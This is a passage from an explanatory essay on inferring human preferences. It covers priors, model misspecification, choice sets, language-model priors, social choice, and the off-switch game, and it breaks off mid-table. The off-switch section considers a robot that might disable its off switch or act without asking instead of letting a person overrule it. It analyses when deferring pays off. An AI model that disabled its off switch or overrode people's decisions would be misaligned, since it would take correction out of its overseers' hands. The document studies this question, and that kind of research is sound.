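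In the simulations, each person cared about ten features of an action, with weights drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. She chose her orders from ten actions, and β was 2. The researchers then gave robots incorrect lists of features. A robot that was missing some features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Extra, irrelevant features did little harm. Robots with these features obeyed more often than correctly built ones, but they still did better than a robot that simply followed orders and eventually gained as much as possible.

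These robots used maximum likelihood, so they had no prior over the weights and adopted whichever weights made the person's orders most probable. The damage therefore came entirely from the hypothesis space. A designer can't avoid the problem by leaving out the prior, because the list of features already rules out some preferences.

A designer can also exclude a preference by choosing too simple a formula. Milli and colleagues give an abstract example that we can illustrate with slices of cake. Suppose a robot that serves cake to a woman describes each slice by its sweetness and how filling it is, both of which increase with size, and its reward function can only add up weighted features. The robot can conclude that she wants more cake, wants less, or doesn't care, but not that she likes a medium slice best. However often she orders one, the robot will treat her order as a mistake and bring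 her a large or a small slice.

When in doubt, then, a designer should add features, but nobody can add a feature they haven't thought of, such as the pencil marks on the living-room wall. Milli and colleagues therefore also gave the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeyed the first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the same action. If the check failed too often, the robot treated its list of features as probably wrong and kept obeying. With features missing, this robot did better than the one without the check, and with a complete list it did equally well.

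The check detects orders that the robot cannot explain. The woman who tells the painting robot to stop because of the pencil marks would not trigger it, because the robot can explain her order as a dislike of the colour.

### When the machine misjudges how error-prone people are

The weight of the prior also depends on β, which represents how randomly the robot assumes the human acts. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β can change what a Bayesian robot does, but not what a maximum-likelihood robot does.

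If the designer of the machine that starts at 1% sets β four times too high, the machine expects so many mistakes that an observation which should count 4 to 1 counts only 1.41 to 1. After six net observations, a machine with the right β would assign the truth a probability of 97.6%, but this one assigns it 7.5% and still acts on its prior. If the designer instead sets β at half its true value, three observations change the machine's probabilities as much as six should.

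The maximum-likelihood robot avoids this because its two errors cancel. If it assumes the person is more random than she is, it also infers that she cares more about everything, by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer it to the theoretically optimal robot, and they are right if the person is noisily rational. But they acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational, and the result doesn't cover someone who gives in to temptation.

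### Outcomes nobody has observed

Some outcomes are too rare or too final for a machine to learn how much people mind them by watching what people do. A household robot, for example, won't see enough house fires to learn from its owner's behaviour how much she minds them.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, studied a robot in this position. Alice, an engineer, writes a reward function that sends the robot to a target and favours dirt paths over grass. She doesn't consider lava, and the maps she tests it on contain none. When the robot later encounters lava, it could drive into it if it took her reward function literally.

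The paper's robot treats what Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, on the assumption that she was trying to get good behaviour on the maps she had in mind:

P(written reward given true reward) ∝ exp(true value of the resulting behaviour on the test maps / β)

Here β stands for how error-prone the robot assumes Alice to be. Since her maps had no lava, any bonus or penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on them. Reading her reward function therefore leaves the robot's prior about lava unchanged.

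A robot can be uncertain whether lava is good or bad and still cross it. If its prior treats the two as equally likely, lava is worth zero on average, and a robot that maximizes average reward will take a shortcut through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample reward functions that fit the evidence and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Lava has a very low reward under at least some of these functions, so the robot goes around it.

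In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the new maps, and the robot entered it less often than one that followed Alice's reward function literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square, as long as Alice had defined her reward directly on those numbers. All the methods did much worse when she relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because there was a fair chance that the classifier would mistake some lava for the target. In a further test, lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another, and the robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

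The experiments show that a machine can avoid a danger its designer forgot, but this depends on a rule about risk that nobody inferred from Alice. According to the paper, the same rule would keep the robot away from a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one before. Avoiding unfamiliar things is sensible for a robot near lava, but a patient who has run out of other treatments may well want to try an untested drug. How much risk to take with someone's life or property is a value judgement, and in this design the engineer makes it for every unfamiliar outcome at once.

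Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, which the paper discusses in an appendix. Suppose a robot can paint a wall or leave it alone, and two reward functions fit the evidence. Under one, painting is better by 3, and under the other, leaving the wall alone is better by 1. With the same evidence and prior, the robot's choice depends on which outcome the designer counts as zero. If the bare wall counts as zero, the worst case for painting is −1, so the robot leaves the wall alone. If the painted wall counts as zero, the worst case for leaving it alone is −3, so the robot paints.

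Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. A robot that uses its starting position as the reference tends to stay put when it is very unsure. One that uses the average behaviour from the test maps tries to do what it would have done there. The third option compares each path with the others available. The second worked best in their trials, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

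They think the real solution will be for the robot to ask. Asking can provide evidence where behaviour provides none, and for something like a house fire it may be the only acceptable way to get that evidence. In this case, though, the robot would ask Alice, its engineer, so it would learn what she wants, which may differ from what the people who live with it want.

### What the machine does in the meantime

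A machine has to act before it has all the evidence. In the example with model A, a machine that starts by assigning the truth a probability of 1% keeps that probability below 50% until n reaches 4, which takes about a week of dinners. During that week, it serves the woman as if she had different preferences.

Suppose a company sells a million of these machines with a perfectly accurate prior, and exactly 1% of its customers have a particular set of unusual preferences. The machines then get 10,000 households wrong for about a week each, until the evidence overrides the prior. The company could argue that no other prior would lead to fewer mistakes in total, which is a reasonable defence if a mistake matters equally whoever suffers it. But people with unusual preferences suffer nearly all of these mistakes. A designer who thought that unfair might give rare preferences more weight than their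 frequency justifies, or have the machine ask everyone about their preferences before it does anything.

A machine that chooses the wrong dinners for a week before correcting its prior does little damage, but a later correction can't undo an irreversible first act. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the robot built the wrong shape after a single move when its prior for the right shape was low enough.

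Early actions can also cut off the evidence that would have corrected them. A machine that infers that the woman wants to be healthy may stop buying cake, and so never see her choose between cake and fruit. Milli and colleagues exclude this by assuming that nothing the robot does affects what happens at the next step, so their convergence results don't apply to a machine whose shopping affects what she can choose later.

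Maximum-likelihood estimation partly remedies bad early decisions. A robot that uses it follows a person's first order whenever some set of preference weights makes that order the best choice, as long as the designer allows large enough weights. No other robot that acts on an estimate of the person's preferences is more obedient on the first order. A Bayesian robot may refuse a reasonable first order because its prior can make the order look like a mistake.

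Another option is to have the robot obey every order for a fixed period while it learns. This keeps the prior from affecting what the robot does early on, but the robot will also carry out mistaken orders. The period would need to be longest for people who make many mistakes, because their orders are the noisiest evidence and the robot takes longer to learn what they want. These people also have the most to gain in the end from a robot that can overrule them.

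### Whether a prior can be neutral

A designer who tries to avoid making a value judgement can still favour some behaviours over others. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior, for instance, treats every reward within a fixed range as equally probable, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can make some behaviours more probable than others before the machine has observed any.

A designer cannot always make a machine's prior neutral about both what a person wants and what she will do. For example, a woman stands at a junction with one restaurant in the street on the left and two in the street on the right. If the prior gives each restaurant a one-third chance of being her favourite, the machine predicts that she will turn right with a probability of two thirds. To make both turns equally likely, the designer would have to give the restaurant on the left a probability of one half and the others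 one quarter each.

Lazzati and Metelli choose a prior that is neutral about behaviour, making every policy equally probable in the environment where the machine watches the person. They note that this may not hold in a different environment. In the example, if another restaurant opened, the designer would need a new prior to stay neutral between the streets. They present their prior as a mathematical tool that is less optimistic than picking any reward function that fits the observed behaviour and less cautious than planning for the worst of those functions. They don't claim that people's preferences follow it.

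Under their prior, if the machine assumes that the person acts optimally, the average of the reward functions that fit her behaviour gives 1 to each action the machine saw her take and 0 to anything else she could have done in the same situation. This is the reward function from Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, under which she wants exactly what she does.

In one of the simulations, an expert on a 10 by 10 grid walked right for a few squares and stopped. The researchers then reversed the controls, so that the action for moving right moved the walker left, and the machine largely replayed the expert's actions. If the expert had been heading for something on the right, the machine would have gone the wrong way. Copying may be a reasonable default when a designer knows nothing else, but adopting it means taking a view on whether people care about their actions or the results.

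The machine's starting assumptions also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose it compares two meals that differ by 20 grams of sugar and $5, and it gives the weight on each feature the same bell curve around zero. If sugar is measured in grams, the machine starts with an 84% probability that the difference in sugar matters more to the person than the difference in price. Measuring sugar in teaspoons of 4 grams each lowers that probability to 50%. A designer who uses grams therefore unintentionally builds in the assumption that health usually matters more than money.

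A prior over every computable reward function doesn't solve this, because the designer still needs a rule for weighting them, and simplicity is a poor one for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give. A broad prior is still much better than a narrow one. After the woman has bought enough meals, the machine that uses grams and the machine that uses teaspoons will reach the same estimate of her preferences, though their estimates may still differ for outcomes she has never faced.

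### Priors taken from language models

Several recent projects get the prior from a pretrained language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about what people want. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to reason about how a particular user would trade off the features of a choice. The system turns these trade-offs into the average weights of a bell-shaped prior and updates them by Bayes' rule as the user makes real choices. It needs no records of earlier choices to build this prior, whereas informative priors are usually fitted to other users' choices. Prompting the language model with the user's past choices and having it predict new ones directly was never significantly more accurate than this method, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

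The updating is useful, and it gives the user a chance to correct the language model's estimate. But someone still has to set the width of the bell curve, and the narrower it is, the more choices the user must make before they outweigh that estimate.

A language model can also help with preferences that the designer never thought of. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game so that the list of possible goals can change during a conversation. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later say that the cake should be vanilla, serve 12 people and contain no dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. The method can therefore add a goal that was missing at the start, which Bayes' rule alone cannot do. However, Ma and colleagues do not claim that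 the method converges on what the person wants.

Spizzirri, the critic of assistance games from an earlier section, thinks that specifying values becomes dangerous when the specification stops updating from the process it governs. By that test, a list of goals that can grow is an improvement. But the language model that proposes the goals usually stays fixed while the machine is in use, so it can be slow to propose goals that are improbable under its training.

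In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions as code, and a search keeps and improves those that best explain the demonstrations. People can read the code to see what the machine has inferred, which is hard to do with a neural network.

A prior from a language model can also be badly wrong. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function for simulated robots, and a second model learned corrections to it from preferences. For one walking task, the language model correctly identified forward speed, upright posture and torso height as the three things that mattered, but it combined them in a way that rewarded the robot for not walking. The second model had to cancel part of this prior before it could improve on it, and learning was slower than with a crude prior that rewarded keeping the torso upright. On another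 set of tasks, the language model's reward function was the best of the three priors tested. Data did correct the bad prior on the walking task, and the researchers could see the mistake because everyone knew the robot was supposed to walk.

Language models also have biases that are harder to see. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that every model it tested was initially biased towards heads when predicting coin flips. In one family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, size made no substantial difference. A bias about coins is harmless, but no engineer chose it, and the same could be true of a model's assumptions about other things, such as cake.

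Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, admit that a trustworthy model of the prior may not exist. In their method, a language model proposes a few guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. They use these scores rather than the model's own probabilities, which often change with typos or the length of a text. The model also predicts how the user would answer a question and rates how well each possible action would satisfy her. The assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort.

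On simulated household tasks, with users whose preferences it had never seen, this assistant satisfied 49.5% of preferences. That rose to 56% when the researchers showed the language model examples of other users' preferences. An earlier system trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. The assistant's model of the user differed from the simulated user it served, which makes the test fairer, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real people.

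In the question-answering tests, a single language model did all of these jobs. If the model's outputs reflect the false belief that people who order cake secretly want to be stopped, it may propose that goal, rate the conversation as supporting it, simulate the user agreeing and give hiding the cake a high rating. A real user could still object, but only if the assistant asked her or gave her a chance to correct it.

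These methods shift some choices from the engineer who builds the assistant to the company that trained the language model, which selected the text and decided how to adjust the model afterwards, and to the annotators whose comparisons it paid for. The people who wrote the text also have an influence, and some groups write far more than others. This could be fairer than relying on one engineer's opinion, since the model draws on millions of people. But it makes the prior harder to question, because the engineer may not know what it contains. Assistants from different firms could also share the same bias if they use the same language model. *Agentic-Priors* at least has the model state its trade-offs, so a user could in principle read them and object before the machine acts.

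## Which behaviour counts as evidence, and who should decide

Whatever prior a machine starts with, only the behaviour that its designer counts as evidence can correct it. In the scheme that Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice, the machine applies noisy rationality to the options that the designer assumes the person had. It values each option by what the designer says it would have meant for the robot's behaviour:

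P(choice c given R) = exp(R(what c meant)/β) / [sum of exp(R(what d meant)/β) over every option d]

The machine infers a person's preferences by comparing what she did with the options she turned down, so what it learns depends on which options the designer thinks were open to her.

| What the person does | Options the designer assumes | What her choice means |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths | The two paths | That path is better |
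| Demonstrates a task | Every path she could have shown | The path she showed is better than the rest |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path is better if it bends smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Standing still is better than carrying on |
| Scolds the robot | Praising or scolding | The path she expected is better than the one it took |

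The designer knows the options for certain only in the first row, because he or she chose which ones to present. In the other rows, the designer has to guess them. Suppose a woman switches off a robot vacuum because her phone is ringing. Under the rule in the table, the robot infers that she would rather it stood still than cleaned the hall, when she only wanted quiet.

Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations, which are even harder to observe. If the woman scolds a robot that has cleaned three rooms out of four, it is better to infer that she expected four than that cleaning three is bad. But the designer has to guess what she expected.

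Instructions also take part of their meaning from what the speaker didn't say. A robot that stands still is obeying the order "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues propose applying this reasoning to the type of feedback as well. If a person switches the robot off when she could have pushed its arm to correct it, her choice suggests that switching it off was more appropriate. The inference fails if she didn't know the arm would respond to a push.

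### When the machine is wrong about the options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied mistakes about which options a person considered. In their example, a supermarket sells an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

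Suppose a shopper who sees both packs buys the flashy one with probability 0.8 if she likes flashy packaging and 0.2 if she wants good value. If the robot assumes she saw both, it counts each purchase of the flashy pack as 4 to 1 evidence that she likes flashy packaging, and ten purchases multiply the odds by about a million. But if she only ever noticed the flashy pack, she would have bought it whatever her preference, so the ten purchases are no evidence of which kind she prefers.

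Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes, based on how the robot's assumed options differ from the person's real ones and whether the person could choose the best option overall. They then simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Regret here is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the real options, so a negative figure means it did better.

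| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some extra | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because most errors were too small to change the robot's route. Assuming that the person had options she didn't have did no harm on average when she could choose the best option overall, because the robot correctly inferred that her choice was better than the options she lacked. When the best option wasn't available to her, the same reasoning led the robot to infer that her choice was better than something she would have preferred.

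The last class was by far the worst, with regret as high as 24.7 in one case. Suppose someone dislikes both long walks and lava but can take only two routes, both 30 steps long, one with 10 squares of lava and the other with 12. She takes the route with 10. The robot doesn't know about the other route and assumes that she could have taken 20 steps with 4 squares of lava, or 15 steps with 2. Her route is the longest the robot considers and has the most lava, so it infers that she likes long walks and lava, when she dislikes both. If the robot's list of options had included the route she rejected, it would have had at least one correct comparison. In the supermarket, the list includes every pack she noticed, but she noticed only one, so the robot has no correct comparison there either.

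Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst class less likely, and that a robot fall back on some safe behaviour when a person does something outside the options it assumed. The first suggestion wouldn't help the shopper, whose robot already assumes too many options. It also rests on experiments with mostly random sets of options, as they acknowledge, and what people overlook in a shop isn't random. In their one test with a realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had also rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That one mistaken option led to a regret of 0.666.

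Part of the designer's job is factual, since an eye-tracker could show whether the shopper noticed the cheap pack. It is harder to say what options a smoker has when he lights a cigarette each evening. Each cigarette is evidence that he wants to smoke if he could have refrained, but it shows nothing about his preferences if the craving left him no alternative. Researchers can measure the strength of a craving, but someone still has to decide how strong it must be before refraining stops counting as an option.

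### Reading preferences from the state of the world

People also leave evidence of their preferences without meaning to. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, describe a robot whose owner, Alice, sends it to a door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has lived there for some time, so she has probably been walking around it. The robot considers the ways she could have behaved before it arrived, and favours reward functions that make the present state of the room probable.

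Suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one crossing in ten, and a person who cared never would. After 20 crossings, an intact vase is about 8 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't, and after 100 crossings, about 38,000 times. The designer therefore has to decide how long a history to assume. In the simulations, when the assumed history was too long, the robot still learned what not to do but was worse at learning what Alice wanted done. For example, two apples in a basket suggest that Alice likes picking apples if she has had only a few minutes to pick them, but not if she has had all day.

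Shah and colleagues compared their method with robots that penalize change. One of these immediately broke a toy train to stop its position from changing. In another version of the task, the train needed a fresh battery to keep running. The robots that penalized change treated using up a battery as damage, so they let the train stop unless Alice's instructions mentioned it. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences from the state of the room, where one battery was gone and the train was running, delivered the next battery.

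The value judgement here is that existing arrangements are good unless somebody says otherwise. The best defence is that people rarely think to ask for what they already have. They don't usually tell a cleaner not to break the vases, for example. A robot that ignores the state of the room will treat everything its owner forgot to mention as worthless. Breaking a vase is also harder to undo than leaving it alone, because the robot can't mend it afterwards, while an owner who dislikes it can still throw it out.

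This defence works best in a home that its owner arranged. A robot maintaining a city's pavements might find few ramps and infer that nobody wants them, although wheelchair users had little say in the design. The method assumes that the preferences that matter belong to the people who shaped a place, and that they were free to shape it differently. It also misses things people want but did nothing to produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which exists in spite of what people do.

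They acknowledge that the inferred preferences usually favour the status quo, while an owner's instructions usually call for some change. Their robot adds the two together, using a weight the researchers tuned. They suggest that a robot could instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants. Asking would also protect her from a robot that starts harvesting apples when she has asked for something else.

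### When people say one thing and do another

If a robot asks a person what she wants, her answer may contradict her behaviour. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would go fast, while one that gave her a questionnaire would save energy. The designers of either car could claim to have measured her "true" view. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how designers programmed the car.

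Some of these conflicts disappear once the designer states the options properly. Suppose each of 100 drivers gains 2 units from driving fast and loses 0.05 units to the pollution from each fast car, including their own. If the environmentalist alone slows down, she loses 2 and gains 0.05. If everybody slows down, she loses 2 and gains 5. She can consistently drive fast and say in a questionnaire that people should drive slowly, because her answer is about everyone's speed and when driving she chooses only her own.

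The woman who eats cake in the evening and says she wishes she ate less is harder to explain this way, because both her words and her behaviour concern her own dinner. Jeon and colleagues' scheme lets a designer combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. The relative sizes of the βs determine how much words count relative to actions.

For instance, suppose the environmentalist values her preferred speed 1 unit more than the other, and β is 1 for driving. Each fast trip then multiplies the odds that she prefers driving fast by about 2.7. If the designer expects people to speak carefully and sets β to 0.2 for speech, one statement in favour of driving slowly divides those odds by about 148. Five fast trips, less than three days of commuting, cancel this out. People act far more often than they answer questionnaires, so a designer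 who wants statements to matter has to weight them heavily or count a habit as one choice instead of hundreds.

Russell's third principle, that information about preferences comes ultimately from behaviour, doesn't resolve the conflict between a driver's actions and her words, since speaking is behaviour too. The best argument for trusting her actions is that she gives something up when she acts. A slow journey takes up her time, while she gives up nothing by answering a questionnaire and may answer to impress. The best argument for trusting her words is that she can think about consequences she ignores while driving, and can correct the machine when it infers the wrong preference. I find the second argument more persuasive when she wants help with a habit.

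 A machine that always trusted her actions wouldn't believe she wanted to change until she had already changed.

Baum considers letting designers choose whichever measurement they think gives the better result, much as a government might make organ donation the default. But the designers would then have to decide whether speed or energy matters more, which is the kind of ethical question they hoped to avoid by asking the person whose preferences they are measuring.

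### Whose comparisons train a language model

A machine that learns from many people also needs a rule about whose behaviour to use. Jeon and colleagues note that letting a robot adapt to its users takes control away from its designers. They think this may be desirable in a home robot but not in a self-driving car, where designers might need to enforce some constraints in advance.

Developers of language models choose the people whose comparisons they use. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English, though they could explain their rankings in their own language. They did the same kind of task as the paid annotators whose comparisons train models, but OpenAI recruited them for research, so these figures don't describe its annotators.

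OpenAI asked each participant to rank four answers to each of up to 20 prompts by personal preference. If a developer instead tells raters to apply the company's guidelines, their rankings mostly reflect how they understood the guidelines. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a second task from the same study, in which participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own.

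Hitzig and colleagues published the results in two versions. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that conflict. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The core version includes criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but none for explaining the Islamic context.

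Even the full version loses some disagreement when Hitzig and colleagues turn it into a score. They multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, it scores zero, the same as a criterion nobody cares about. A criterion with 16 raters also counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single rater. Only the person who added a criterion rated it, so this rule favours the criteria that the researchers supplied.

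In a follow-up with 982 people, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they reflected the average preference better than they reflected most participants' own preferences.

### Whose views, how measured, how combined

Baum says that anyone who wants a machine to follow society's views must decide whose views count (standing), how to measure them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). He argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the machine, because any process for making them must already include some people and use some method. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

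A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers doesn't take into account the preferences of the people who breathe its exhaust. Counting every adult's preferences would still leave out children, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. It would also leave out animals, whose behaviour a machine could observe but might easily misread, and future generations, whose views a designer could include only by asking someone to speak for them.

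The way researchers measure preferences can change the result even when everyone agrees on whom to ask. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Part of the variation came from differences in subject, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rate.

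Combining people's preferences is difficult even when they are measured perfectly. Suppose three raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no answer beats both of the others by majority. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these rankings gives all three answers the same score, although every rater has a clear favourite.

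The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is general. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the position paper Russell co-authored, sets out several of his conditions for a rule that combines individual rankings. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent ranking, and compare two options only by how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rule that meets these conditions and respects unanimous preferences is one that always follows the same person's preferences.

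A designer can avoid Arrow's result by measuring how strongly people feel, but then needs a common scale and a formula for combining the results. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to several people and leave this formula to the designers. It could be the sum of everyone's rewards, as in Russell's proposal, or the reward of whoever does worst. If one heating schedule is worth 10, 10 and 1 to three flatmates and another 6, 6 and 5, the first has the higher total, 21 against 17, but the second has the higher minimum, 5 against 1.

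People may also change their behaviour once they know that a machine is learning from it. Suppose a heating system will be set to the average of the temperatures that two people choose during a trial week. One wants 20 degrees and chooses 20. The other wants 24, so she chooses 28 to bring the average to 24. Fickinger and colleagues show that, if people care little about the trial compared with what follows, hardly any deterministic rule gives each person a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. The exceptions are rules that allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. But a week at 28 degrees is unpleasant, and they find that such drawbacks can reduce the incentive to mislead. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns of a more drastic tactic, changing society itself to alter its combined views.

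Several authors conclude that social choice, or combining people's views into a collective decision, can't replace moral judgement. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), it seems unable to settle the deeper questions of whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that social choice only moves the moral commitments to places where they are often hard to see.

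### Making the choices in the open

If designers can't avoid these judgements, they can at least publish them and let the people affected make or help make them. The appeal of this view is what Seth Baum calls procedural: people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Openness also has a practical advantage, because outsiders who know a developer's rule for combining views can work out whom the rule favours and try another on the same data.

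OpenAI's study is a useful test because the company used the results to revise its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. To compare participants' rankings with the document, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

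The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it looks, because some of it may come from the ranking model's earlier training rather than from what the Spec says. OpenAI acknowledges that this training used data on human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec.

Researchers and language models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed these against safety policy, product plans and risks that the rankings couldn't show, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. Some of this caution was reasonable, because participants had judged each conversation separately. Someone who wanted fewer limits on erotica, for example, hadn't had to consider children's safety. But the participants had no vote on the final changes, and OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

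The exercise was therefore much more open than participatory. OpenAI published its data, methods and a frank list of limitations, so anyone can check whether combining the answers differently would have led to different proposals. Participants influenced the document, but the company made the decisions. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in mechanisms like this one to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. A survey like this gives the public much less than control, because the company can set aside the results.

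Critics can also object that designers still decide what people are asked. OpenAI chose the prompts, supplied the answers and wrote the first six criteria, and it says its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. Someone who thought a chatbot shouldn't discuss a subject at all could rank four answers about it and add a criterion, but couldn't remove the subject from the study or ask why OpenAI had left another one out.

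Somebody has to write the agenda for any vote, so this objection can't rule out participation altogether. It matters less when participants can change the agenda and check how the organizers interpreted their answers. OpenAI let participants add criteria but didn't ask them whether the proposed changes to the Spec matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges that it could only be sure by going back to ask them about both the changes and the resulting model behaviour.

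## Whether the machine defers to the person or to its designer

A machine can override people even if they helped write its rules, as OpenAI's participants partly did. Deference here means letting a person's decision stand, including a decision to stop the machine. Russell's argument depends on this deference because he doesn't promise that his machines will be right about what people want.

### Two tests of deference

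Two comparisons help to separate the person's effect on a machine from the designer's. One is to change what the person wants while keeping the designer's choices fixed. If the machine then acts differently, it is responding to her. The other is to change the designer's choices while the person stays the same, in which case any difference in how the machine acts is a response to its designer.

A machine's conclusion about what a person wants may depend on both the person's behavior and the designer's choice of human model. In the cake example, a machine with human model A gives a 99.6% probability that a woman wants cake if she eats it on seven evenings out of ten, and 0.02% if she eats it on two. If the designer switches to model B, the probability for seven evenings falls to 43%.

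A robot with the fixed goal of a clean floor fails the first test, since it cleans regardless of what its owner wants. A light switch does well on both, because it turns on the lamp when a person presses it, whatever the electrician's opinions were. But a light switch can't help with anything the person hasn't asked for. Preference-inferring machines are useful because they act on guesses about wishes that people haven't spelled out, and every guess needs assumptions. So the tests matter most when the machine's guess and the person's own decision could conflict.

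The first test also has a limit. If two people want different things but eat the same dinners, a machine that learns only from their dinners can't respond to the difference.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to find out when a machine would let a person overrule it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which may mean disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's sole aim is to produce value for the person, but only she knows what the action is worth to her.

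Suppose a household machine could sell a woman's old piano. Selling it is worth 10 to her if she would be glad to see it go and −10 if she would miss it. The designer's prior gives a 60% chance that she would be glad. Selling it without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine asks first and she always decides correctly, it sells the piano only when she would be glad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

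The theorem generalizes this. For a rational person, the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's next best option, is the smaller of two amounts:

- average benefit of the action when it is good × probability that it is good
- average harm of the action when it is bad × probability that it is bad

For the piano these are 6 and 4, so waiting gains 4, the difference between 6 and 2. Neither amount can be negative, so a machine that serves a rational person never loses by waiting. It gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a machine that is 99% sure she would be glad gains 0.1 by asking.

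The machine gains from waiting only because her decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 1, half as much as selling the piano at once, so the machine would do better to sell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a robot that lightning might switch off. The robot has no reason to leave itself exposed, because a strike gives it no information about what she wants.

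The person may also know facts that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that even a robot that knew her preferences exactly could choose an action she knows would be disastrous, so it would still need an off switch.

### When the machine expects her to make mistakes

The theorem assumes a rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then consider someone who is noisily rational and lets the robot go ahead with probability

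1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where U is what the action is worth to her and β is the randomness parameter. The piano is worth 10 or −10, so β fixes how often the machine expects her to answer correctly.

| Prior that she would be glad | β | Chance that she answers correctly | Value of selling at once | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | near 0 | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 73% | 2 | 3.31 |
| 60% | 20 | 62% | 2 | 2.22 |
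| 60% | 40 | 56% | 2 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 10 | 73% | 8 | 6.31 |

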